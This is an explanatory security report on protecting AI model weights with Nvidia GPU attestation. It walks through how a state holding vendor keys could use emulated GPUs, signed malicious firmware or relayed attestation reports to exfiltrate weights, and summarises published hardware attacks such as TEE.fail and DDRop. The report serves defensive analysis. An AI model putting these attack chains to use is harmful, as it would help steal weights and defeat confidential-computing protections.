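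If copies exist of the secrets that Nvidia fuses into GPUs, a state could use them to impersonate a particular GPU. Since the firmware's hash isn't secret, the state could compute the right attestation key for any firmware and claim to be running it. It would still need control of the host or the link to answer in place of the real GPU. The impersonation would leave no new certificate for anyone to find. Two reports from one GPU in two places would be suspicious, but the state could avoid that by disconnecting the real one. Nvidia would be best placed to notice, since its revocation service receives queries about the certificate from every verifier.

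Changing the chip's design requires no false signature. The change could weaken the GPU's random-number generator or add a hidden command that copies out memory. The state has to introduce it before manufacturing, years before it knows which customers will use the chips, and still needs a way to collect the leaked data. Every chip made from the altered design permanently contains the evidence, but finding it requires examining the silicon.

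### Three attempts to obtain the weights

The first section's example, in which a developer runs encrypted weights on a rented cluster, shows how these powers combine.

#### An emulated GPU with a minted certificate

In this attack, the state has one of Nvidia's certifying keys and an accomplice at the cloud provider. The developer's confidential virtual machine starts on a genuine Intel or AMD processor, and the hypervisor attaches the emulated GPU to it. When the broker sends its nonce, the emulator signs it together with measurements copied from the manifests. The certificate chain ends in Nvidia's real root, so all four conditions hold if the revocation service returns "good".

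The developer also checks evidence from the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this as part of the normal procedure on Blackwell systems. The check doesn't expose the emulator, because the virtual machine really is protected and running the expected software. The broker therefore releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the emulator. The emulator has the keys for its end of the link, so the state gets the weights without having compromised Intel or AMD.

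*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI models confidentially, explains that the provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees of a protected environment. The emulated GPU has the same effect, but neither company needs to know about it. A thief with the certifying key and one corrupt administrator could be enough. Nvidia's current documentation also describes an arrangement in which an AI lab controls the whole host and the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary. In that arrangement, the thief would have to break into the lab's software or tamper with the hardware.

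The attack fails if the developer already knows which GPUs are in the cluster. Suppose that the developer recorded the public half *D* of every GPU's device identity key when the cluster was installed. Call the list *L*. The broker now adds a fifth condition:

*D* ∈ *L*

The emulator's own key isn't in *L*, and if it presents a key that is, it can't produce a valid attestation certificate, because the real GPU holds the matching private key. A state with Nvidia's root key could sign a statement that a key belongs to a GPU, but it still couldn't work out an existing GPU's private key.

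The list should contain the public keys. A finished Nvidia verdict includes an identifier for the GPU but not its public key, and someone who can sign certificates may be able to put a recognized identifier into a new certificate. A broker that compared only identifiers might therefore accept the emulator.

The developer also has to make the list before the attack begins. A developer who rents different machines each day has no list to consult, and one with a permanent cluster has to add a new key whenever it replaces a failed GPU. Each addition gives the state another chance to get its own key onto the list. The state could also pass the check without adding a key if it had a copy of a listed GPU's fused secrets.

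#### A genuine GPU with malicious firmware

This time the state can sign both firmware and manifests. It creates a version *F*′ of the GPU's firmware that works normally but also leaks the weights. It then creates a manifest that lists *H*(*F*′) as good. An accomplice installs *F*′ as the VBIOS, or Nvidia's ordinary update process delivers it with a driver.

The GPU is in *L*, the developer's list of known GPUs, so checking the list doesn't help. The GPU starts *F*′, measures it correctly and signs the result with its real attestation key, so every statement in the report is true. The verifier finds *H*(*F*′) in the manifest, the revocation service returns "good", and the broker releases the key.

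*F*′ then has to get the weights out of the cluster. Gu and colleagues show that data leaving the GPU passes through a buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read, and that the GPU encrypts sensitive data before putting it there. *F*′ could use the same buffer but encrypt the weights with a key that the state knows, and the result would look like normal encrypted traffic. An accomplice on the host could collect it, although a large model would take time to copy and strict limits on outgoing data might stop it from leaving the building.

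The developer could reject *F*′ because its measurements are new and insist on firmware it approved earlier, but this works only until the next update. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting a confidential-computing system, requires the operator to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before production keys can be released. A new driver changes that hash, so the developer has to approve the change. The developer has little basis for refusing, because the file comes from Nvidia, carries Nvidia's signature, and may fix a serious vulnerability. If the state also controls the revocation service, it can set a deadline by revoking the older version's manifest.

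#### A genuine GPU with a design flaw

In the last case, the state had someone weaken the random-number generator in the chip's design. Attestation still succeeds because everything it checks is in order: the developer's GPUs are all in *L*, they run honest firmware, and nobody has misused a signing key.

When the GPU and the driver agree on encryption keys, each side normally contributes a random secret that an observer can't guess. A well-designed random number generator might choose from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Suppose a sabotaged one chooses from only 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. Someone who merely recorded the traffic between the two sides could try every possibility on ordinary rented computers until one matched, and then decrypt the weights that were sent to the GPU. They could do this months after recording the traffic.

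This flaw is hypothetical, chosen because its arithmetic is simple. Checking a GPU against the list of known GPUs doesn't reveal the flaw, because every GPU on the list has it. Requiring an earlier firmware version doesn't help either. To get this advantage, the state had to act years ahead and put the same flaw into every customer's chips, including those its own government and companies use. Another country's intelligence service could find the flaw and exploit it too.

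### Forging an identity and decrypting a session

Allen and colleagues consider a spy agency and a manufacturer conspiring to produce valid attestations. They argue that nothing in the protocol's design prevents this, but that the conspirators could not necessarily decrypt what is inside a protected environment already running on a GPU. They could add a fake protected environment to the network, possibly undetected.

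Nvidia's certifying keys and the GPU's attestation key are for signing, while a separate set of keys encrypts traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these encryption keys on an H100, for different directions and types of data, all derived from one master secret that the driver and the GPU agree on at start-up. In an SPDM handshake of this kind, the two sides combine fresh random secrets, and the device's long-term key only authenticates the exchange. Someone who later steals a signing key can therefore impersonate the GPU from then on, but can't calculate the master secret from an earlier session.

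The attacker has to be present at the start of a session. With a minted certificate or a copy of the GPU's secrets, they could answer the driver in the GPU's place while opening a separate session with the real GPU. They would then decrypt the data from each side, copy it, and re-encrypt it for the other. The model would run correctly, perhaps a little more slowly.

New firmware can't be used to access a running session either. Nertney explains that the hardware prevents firmware changes between loading and the next reset. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory during a reset, before the host can see that memory. A design flaw such as the weak generator, by contrast, affects every session, including those already under way.

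Protecting a running session may do less to secure model weights than it seems, however. Someone who controls the host can't read the session but can end it, since attestation doesn't guarantee availability. The attacker could crash the virtual machine, attach an emulated GPU, and wait for the developer's software to restart and request the decryption key again. The weights are the same after the restart, so the attacker could steal them then. Data that exists only during one session, such as a user's conversation with the model, is better protected.

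### Whether the vendor is trusted anyway

A good objection to much of this analysis is that anyone who runs a model on an Nvidia GPU already trusts Nvidia, with or without attestation. A GPU works on readable weights, so Nvidia could always have designed it to leak them. Attestation stops the cloud provider's administrators from easily reading the weights, and doesn't make reading them easier for anyone else. On this view, Nvidia's control of the signing keys adds little to the risk its customers already accept.

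Developers of large models have no practical way to avoid trusting the chip, because the alternatives are too slow. In multi-party computation, for example, several organisations calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. Allen and colleagues report that a leading system of this kind takes about five minutes to produce one token with a small model of 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's confidential mode adds less than 7% overhead when running a model of similar size.

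But trusting a company's chip design is different from trusting everyone who might ever get access to its keys. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024), a paper on decision-making in online organisations, lists as separate assumptions that the manufacturer has not introduced backdoors and that its attestation keys remain uncompromised. The keys could be compromised even if the manufacturer has introduced no backdoors.

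Let *p*<sub>d</sub> be the probability that a state has put a usable flaw into the design, and *p*<sub>k</sub> the probability that it controls the vendor's keys. A state with the keys also needs a position from which to use them, such as control of the host. Call the probability that it has one *a*. If these probabilities are small, the risk of losing the weights through the vendor is roughly:

*p*<sub>d</sub> + *a* × *p*<sub>k</sub>

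Those who argue that Nvidia is trusted anyway treat the second term as negligible. No one can measure these probabilities, but *p*<sub>k</sub> might be the larger one, for several reasons. A state that wants to alter a chip has to get the change past the engineers who test the design, then wait for manufacturing and delivery. Stealing a signing key may take only one successful intrusion, which can start after the state has decided which developer to attack. A chip's design is fixed at manufacture, but signing keys have to stay secure for as long as verifiers accept them. A state can also use a forged certificate against one customer, whereas a design flaw normally goes to all of them.

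Good key management makes theft harder. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how AMD uses its root key only to sign one further key for each processor family, and keeps the root key in hardware security modules, which sign data without revealing the key. An intruder can't simply copy a key stored this way, but might still get a module to sign something. The modules also offer no protection against a legal order.

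An attacker needs a position on the host, which reduces the risk. *Double Blind Evals* relies on this when it treats collusion between the provider and the manufacturer as unlikely. That is reasonable for two companies with different owners and reputations to protect, but less so if one government has authority over both or one intelligence service has penetrated both. Then *a* could be close to 1 for the developers the state cares about most.

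If attestation did not exist, Nvidia's control over the chip design would still be dangerous. So would its firmware-signing key, since secure boot would still let whoever held it choose what GPUs run. The manifest-signing key would have no use, but with attestation, manifests reduce risk because they are an extra obstacle for malicious firmware. The keys that certify GPUs and sign NRAS verdicts would not help a thief obtain weights without attestation, but they become worth stealing once a key broker releases weights based on those signatures.

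Whether this makes a developer worse off depends on what attestation replaces. On an ordinary rented machine, a dishonest administrator could read the weights without any help from Nvidia, so requiring the attacker to compromise the vendor as well is an improvement. But if a developer with its own guarded building and a record of every GPU relaxed those controls because its machines pass attestation, it would be replacing checks that don't depend on Nvidia's keys with one that does. Better control over the keys would reduce *a* × *p*<sub>k</sub> but leave *p*<sub>d</sub> unchanged.

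## What outside researchers have been able to check in the chip

A weight owner cannot learn from a signature whether a GPU's design or firmware contains a hidden flaw. Finding one requires examining the product itself, and Nvidia employs the people best placed to do that. The main public attempt by outsiders is the IBM and Ohio State study in which Gu and colleagues reconstructed the attestation steps.

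### An H100 seen from outside

The team had no specification to work from. Nvidia's published diagrams name the processors inside the GPU but explain little about what each one does. Its patents are more detailed, but their broad legal language covers many possible designs, so they don't show which one Nvidia built. Nvidia has released the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and most of the other software involved remain closed.

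The researchers therefore studied the GPU by observing the data it exchanged with the rest of the computer. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s. They added code to the open-source driver to record what it sent and received. They couldn't do this with CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source platform for running computations on GPUs, so they replaced some of the libraries it calls with modified copies to see which encryption keys it used.

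This method shows what passes between the driver and the GPU, but the team could only infer what happens inside the GPU. They therefore could not determine which processor, the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2, produces the attestation report. A customer has to trust both anyway, but an auditor would need to know which processor's firmware to request. The answer may also change between generations, because the driver's code suggests that Nvidia is moving some early start-up work to SEC2 from Blackwell onwards.

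A GPU's registers are small storage locations that hold its settings and report its status. The host's administrator can normally read and change them through a 16 MB range of memory addresses, but Nvidia says that confidential mode blocks most of this access. To test this claim, researchers wrote a program that read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with the protection off and then on.

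With the protection off, about 333,000 of the locations (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, and 99.78% returned zero. This is good evidence that the firewall works, although a zero could mean either that a register is blocked or that it doesn't exist. Nvidia says some registers have to stay accessible so that the host can manage the GPU, but no public document explains what all 1,042 contain. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them. Their program only read the registers and didn't test which ones the host can still change.

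### Six routes into the GPU

The team also traced the routes data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. All of them cross hardware that a dishonest host can watch.

| Route | What it carries | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | The driver's instructions and the GPU's replies | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable headers and queue positions |
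| Transfers through the control processor | Blocks of data up to 4,096 bytes in the tests | Encrypted contents, but timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Details of failed memory accesses | Encrypted contents; the host can see when a new fault arrives, which carries little risk |
| Unified memory | Instructions for managing memory shared by processor and GPU | Mostly encrypted, except for the queue that sets the system up |
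| Memory wiping | Orders to erase memory that a program has finished with | Signed but unencrypted orders, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | Model weights, user data and program code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The weakness in the first route comes from a table that lists where the command queues are in memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker on the host can find it by searching memory one page at a time for a stored number that matches the address where it is stored. The attacker can then see which commands are waiting and guess what some of them are, but can't read or rewrite them. By changing the markers that show the next command to read or write, the attacker might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

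The timing signal is weaker. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large ones from small ones. SEC2, which wipes memory, can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. Its signal that a wipe has finished therefore travels unprotected, and someone on the host could alter it.

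A developer would care most about the last route, since the weights travel along it. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect keys for the parts of the GPU that encrypt and decrypt large transfers, which fits Nvidia's description. But they could not see how CUDA handled the data, and call their account of this route "reasoned speculation".

The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply. Nvidia also accepts reports from outside researchers through a disclosure programme, but it pays no bounties, so those researchers look for flaws at their own expense.

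The researchers could not read model weights using any of the weaknesses they found, and they recommend fixes such as encrypting the queue information. These weaknesses would help a dishonest cloud administrator, the attacker Nvidia's design is meant to stop, but would be of little use to a state with access inside Nvidia. The study found no backdoor, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the researchers could not look where a state would probably put one. Firmware that leaked weights in ordinary-looking encrypted traffic would have been hard to recognise from outside.

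### From matching firmware to safe firmware

Customers who can't read the firmware can still compare their measurements of it. If many customers do this and all the measurements match, none of them has received a special version, so a state would have had to give its backdoor to everyone. A match doesn't show that the firmware is safe, because the measurements would also match if everyone had the backdoor.

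To learn more from a measurement, an outsider needs the source code and a reproducible build, a way of compiling the code that always gives exactly the same file. Let *S* be the source code and *F* the firmware on the GPU. The outsider reads *S*, compiles it, and checks that

*H*(Build(*S*)) = *H*(*F*)

If the two hashes match, the GPU is running the code that the outsider read. This check requires both the source code and a reproducible build, because without a reproducible build a vendor could show reviewers clean code and ship something else.

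Little of the code that Nvidia's GPU attestation measures is open. Attestation covers the closed firmware but leaves out the open kernel driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer whose altered driver passed attestation also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements independently, without querying a GPU. The reply gave no method.

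### Reviewers who can read the code

A vendor can let an outside company read its firmware without publishing the code. Microsoft and Google launched a scheme for this, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), in October 2023 with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Bryankel (2023) explains in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that cloud companies already hired experts to audit firmware, but usually only the company that arranged an audit benefited from it. S.A.F.E. lets other customers see a short version of the results.

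Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process at NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers. The vendor supplies internal documents and circuit diagrams and makes its engineers available. The reviewers begin with a threat model, a description of the attacks the device should withstand. They then carry out up to three stages of work:

1. They look for vulnerabilities in individual components, which can include reading the firmware's source code.
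2. They examine how the components interact and which of them trust each other.
3. They test the device's resistance to physical attacks.

This access lets reviewers find problems that would be very hard to see from outside. In one device, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, which made it possible for one to attack the other. On another project, its staff tried to bypass secure boot by disturbing a chip while it ran, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

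Such a review could also become part of attestation. Intel planned to demonstrate this in 2023, using the short reports as assurance about the firmware that a machine measures. Suppose that a reviewer signs a list *A* of the firmware hashes it has examined. A key broker could then add a condition to its policy:

*H*(*F*) ∈ *A*

Malicious firmware with a valid Nvidia signature and a valid Nvidia manifest would now fail unless the reviewer had also approved it. Bryankel argues that a S.A.F.E. review combined with attestation "removes trust in a single entity". That is fair if someone has stolen the vendor's signing keys, because the thief doesn't have the reviewer's keys.

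The claim is weaker if the vendor is cooperating with a state, because the vendor supplies the source code and documents that the reviewer relies on. Bryankel includes the origin of the firmware's code among the things a review covers, which should make it harder to substitute different code later. But reviewers mostly look for mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor can look like an obscure mistake or be too subtle to notice. They also concentrate on what has changed in each new version, so a backdoor that the first review missed could stay in code that nobody reads again.

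The vendor also controls what customers learn. According to Kondziela and colleagues, a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail, and the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor requests it. The review produces a confidential full report and a signed short one for publication, as IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) also describes. The reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if it did not receive enough information, which is its main protection against a secretive vendor. A weight owner with enough buying power could ask for the full report in a contract.

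The Open Compute Project named AMD, SK Hynix and Intel as the first participating vendors, but not Nvidia. AMD was one of the first to prototype a published short audit, for its MI300X GPUs, so the approach can extend to large AI accelerators. To claim the project's endorsement, a vendor must publish the report for a particular combination of product and firmware in a public repository. An endorsement of one firmware version doesn't cover later ones, but customers can check the repository for the version they run.

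The project added a list of security requirements, called S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one company's review service, describes several requirements for accelerators, including a root of trust that resists physical attacks and protection against rolling firmware back to older versions. If a device falls short of a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. These rules would give buyers a common standard, but a vendor could meet them all and still sign a malicious update.

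In the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors and calls for "independent validation", but it does not name anyone who has validated its GPUs.

The H100 has at least one formal outside validation. Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the chip has met Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a government standard for products that perform encryption. Nvidia is seeking the same validation for newer hardware. The cryptographic module of a product called Vera PSC entered the queue in August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026).

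FIPS validation is useful evidence that a product's cryptography meets the standard's requirements. Kondziela and colleagues contrast it with S.A.F.E. because FIPS validation checks a product against an explicit list of requirements instead of searching the firmware for vulnerabilities. The US and Canadian governments run the validation programme, so a certificate would do little to reassure a weight owner who fears that the US government has compelled Nvidia to help it.

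### Comparing a chip with its design

Even a perfect firmware review would not check the silicon. The chip could contain a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to its circuits, such as a few extra components that leak a key. Researchers can look for such changes by photographing the circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design file the factory used to make the chip.

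Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), tested how well this works on four real chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller, more tightly packed circuits. A "red team" emulated tampering by making each chip differ from its design file in ten random places. In each place, the chip had either an extra logic cell (one of the small standard blocks that make up a circuit) or a different cell from the one in the file. Only 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed.

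The "blue team" had to find them. The cells are at the bottom of the chip, under layers of wiring, so the researchers turned each chip over, ground and etched away the silicon on the back, and photographed the cells. Software lined up the images with the design file, searched for signs of logic cells where the file showed only filler, and compared every other cell with a reference image of its type.

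| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. This is encouraging because the researchers consider adding cells the easier way to insert a Trojan. All three misses were replaced cells in the 28 nm chip, where different types of cell look more alike. That chip also produced the most false alarms, but 360 suspicious cells are few enough to check by hand. Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and software to improve the results, and they have published their images and code.

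A leading AI chip would be much harder to check. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use manufacturing processes several generations beyond 28 nm, and their largest pieces of silicon measure roughly 800 mm². At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph that area. Smaller circuits need sharper images, which would take longer still. A well-funded laboratory could use many microscopes, or examine only the security processors if it knew where they were. It would also have to get through the GPU's packaging, and Gu and colleagues note that the packaging's dense layers make it easy to damage the silicon.

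The examination destroys the chip, so a buyer can only test samples. Suppose that someone has altered a fraction *f* of the GPUs in a delivery, and the buyer examines *n* of them at random. Even if the examination never misses a change, the probability that the sample contains no altered GPU is about

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the GPUs are altered, a buyer who examines 20 has an 82% chance of missing every altered one. The buyer would have to examine about 300 to get that chance below 5%. If the change affects every chip, examining one GPU is enough.

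Designers can also try to leave no room for a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The study used designs that hadn't been manufactured, so it doesn't show how well a microscope would detect the attackers' changes. It does suggest that buyers of modern chips can't rely on the layout alone to keep Trojans out.

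For a weight owner worried about the vendor, the choice of reference matters more than any of these practical difficulties. Puschner and colleagues assume that the design is clean and that the attacker works in the factory or in transport. The design file is therefore the trusted reference, as Nvidia's firmware manifest is in attestation. If a state had weakened the random-number generator before the design was finished, the file would contain the weak generator too, and the chip would match it.

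Someone would have to review the design to find that flaw. IOActive recommends such a review for a chip's most sensitive parts, including its root of trust and the circuits that handle long-term secrets. The reviewers would read the code that describes the circuits, then test how the finished chip responds to physical attacks. They could find a weak random-number generator years before anyone used it, but only if Nvidia gave them the real design.

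## Laboratory attacks that forged or borrowed attestation reports

Even if Nvidia is honest and nobody has stolen its keys, a machine can pass attestation when it should fail. Academic researchers have shown this several times since September 2025, sometimes with cheap equipment and sometimes with software alone. Most of their attacks target the main processor, whose report the weight owner checks together with the GPU's. One team also got past Nvidia's GPU attestation by using a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

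### How TEE.fail forged Intel's reports

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, disclosed an attack they named TEE.fail. The name refers to the trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for protected environments such as confidential virtual machines. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, describes extracting a secret key from an Intel server processor with all its security updates installed.

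Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls a TDX attestation report a quote. Three signatures connect a quote to Intel:

1. Intel signs a certificate for a key that belongs to one processor, the provisioning certification key.
2. An Intel program running on the processor uses that key to certify an attestation key.
3. The attestation key signs the quote.

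Someone who learns a processor's certification key can create an attestation key and certify it as in step 2. They can then sign quotes containing any measurements they like, on any computer.

The researchers got the key by watching the processor's memory. A server processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and encrypts the data of protected programs before sending it there. Let *x* be a piece of data, *a* the address where the processor stores it, and *k* the encryption key. The memory chip receives

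*C* = *E*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*, *x*)

Nothing in this formula is random, so the same data at the same address always produces the same *C*. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated *C* without decrypting it. To compute a signature, the processor looks up stored values in an order that depends on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic during a single signature and worked out the key from the repetitions.

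An earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers need to protect a terabyte or more, and adding randomness on that scale would seriously slow them down (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

Previous research put the cost of watching a server's memory this way at around $170,000. TEE.fail did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, one version of which fits in a briefcase. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and physical access to put a device between a memory module and its slot.

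Intel's verification software gave a forged quote its highest status, "UpToDate", even though the measurements in it were nonsense. A weight owner who insisted on fully updated processors would still have accepted the quote. The "UpToDate" result comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at Ritual, which builds on these technologies.

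The team also attacked AMD's newest server processors and recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The key belonged to the program, not to AMD's attestation system, so the virtual machine could leak its secrets while its attestation report remained accurate.

### A report from somebody else's GPU

The researchers next tested two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines. One hosted notebooks for writing and running code, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

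The team combined a forged Intel quote with a real Nvidia report from another computer. It did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or forge Nvidia's signature. The attack worked because, as Goodin explains, the GPU's report isn't tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. He lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

Suppose an attacker used the same method against the key broker in the first section's example. The broker sends a nonce to an ordinary computer that the attacker has presented as a confidential virtual machine. The attacker forwards the nonce to another machine with a genuine GPU, and that GPU signs the nonce along with its own good measurements. The attacker returns this report with a forged Intel quote, and the broker sends the decryption key to the unprotected computer.

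The nonce shows that the report is new, but not which machine requested it. The verifier's other checks also pass because the report accurately describes the GPU that signed it, but that GPU is not the one that will run the model.

The attack depends mainly on the forged Intel quote. If the broker were dealing with a genuine TDX virtual machine running the expected driver, a borrowed report should be much less useful, because the driver sets up an encrypted session with its GPU and someone who has only borrowed a report doesn't have that GPU's keys. Nvidia similarly told Goodin that physical controls and protections such as TDX "reduce the risk to GPUs for this style of attack", but TEE.fail had defeated TDX as well.

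A developer who had recorded the public key of every GPU in the cluster would reject a report from any other GPU. But an attacker who controlled the cluster's hosts could still attach one of its GPUs to their own virtual machine and borrow that GPU's report.

### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

One apparent fix is to include the virtual machine's identity in the nonce. If *PK* is a public key that belongs to the virtual machine, the GPU could receive

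*n*′ = *H*(*n*, *PK*)

instead of the broker's original nonce *n*. The signed report would then refer to one virtual machine. However, the attacker can calculate *n*′ too and forward it to the distant GPU, which signs whatever nonce it receives. To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to establish which virtual machine it is connected to and include the answer in what it signs.

Researchers have found a similar problem in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods of tying attestation evidence to the connection. With all seven, an attacker could show the client a legitimate server's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a malicious server. The affected systems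 include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The tests covered connections to servers, not links to GPUs, but they suggest that adding an identifier to a message is not enough.

As of August 2026, the procedure in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still relied on two separate reports. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing clusters of confidential virtual machines, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each machine. If trustworthy software in a genuine virtual machine collected both parts, the customer has good reason to think they belong together, unless an attacker can forge the processor's part.

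Intel and AMD are also introducing trusted I/O, which uses hardware to bring a device such as a GPU into a virtual machine's protected environment. Intel (2026) advertises its version, TDX Connect, as giving "end-to-end protection" for AI workloads. This could make a borrowed report much harder to use, since the processor would track which GPU belongs to which virtual machine. But it is unclear from Intel's claim whether Nvidia's own report now identifies the virtual machine. If the customer learns about the connection only from the processor's evidence, someone with an extracted processor key could probably forge that evidence too.

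*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines Nvidia's B300 system, in which several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can check the processor's evidence and whether the GPU is in confidential mode, but can't yet get attestation evidence for the program that manages the switches, its configuration, or the tables that determine where the switches send data.

A weight owner should therefore assume the gap is still open unless a supplier can show that a relayed report fails on the exact system being rented.

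### Other attacks on processor attestation

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack disclosed a month earlier. WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It also cost less than $1,000 and took under 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging SGX reports. The researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain service, and received the secret that protected the network's confidential data.

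Another team published the Battering RAM attack at about the same time. Its device redirected memory accesses while the server was running, which let an attacker reach protected memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness. Battering RAM also worked only on DDR4. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the newer DDR5 memory has a different command format, which blocks the redirection.

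That obstacle lasted about a year, until *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack on DDR5 in September 2026. The attack uses a device with $159 worth of parts that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data in place of new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

The team used this to falsify a TDX report without extracting any key. It started a virtual machine containing software of its choice, then replaced the recorded measurement of that software with the measurement of a legitimate program. When the virtual machine requested a report, Intel's own trusted firmware produced a valid one containing the false measurement. Intel had no leaked key to revoke, and a weight owner who accepted reports only from approved processors would still have accepted this one if the processor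 was on the approved list.

In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and put everything back. The victim's attestation status did not change. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's technology.

Some attacks don't require touching the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud provider disable part of AMD's memory protection as the server starts, then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack works every time. AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability because its threat model already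 assumes that the provider's start-up firmware may be malicious, and it listed firmware updates for three generations of processors.

### A longer record of extracted AMD keys

Attackers had extracted keys from AMD processors well before these cases. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, trace these attacks to 2019, when Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that someone could install old, vulnerable firmware on a server, extract the key that signed its reports, and then claim to be running any firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't fix this because the key never changed.

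AMD redesigned the system so that each firmware version has its own key. The chip starts from a secret root seed *s*<sub>255</sub> and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

In simplified form, version *v* of the firmware receives a key derived from *s*<sub>*v*</sub>. It can calculate the seeds for older versions by continuing to hash, but not those for newer versions, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 5 therefore can't sign a report as version 6, but anyone who obtains *s*<sub>255</sub> can sign as any version.

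In 2021, Buhren and others obtained the seeds of three generations of AMD chips by disturbing the voltage during startup. Shen and Qin's software-only attack, described earlier, recovers the root seed from AMD's third-generation server chips, called Milan. They told AMD about the second part of the attack in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

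That is a poor answer for someone who relies on the reports. The new design was meant to keep a flaw in old firmware from undermining reports about newer firmware, but on Milan it doesn't. Requiring the latest version doesn't protect a weight owner from this attack, because a forged report can list that version. Refusing to release weights to Milan processors would be safer.

### Attacks the vendors exclude

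Intel and AMD don't dispute that TEE.fail works. Intel's security bulletin *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the technique applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same response to a related attack. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

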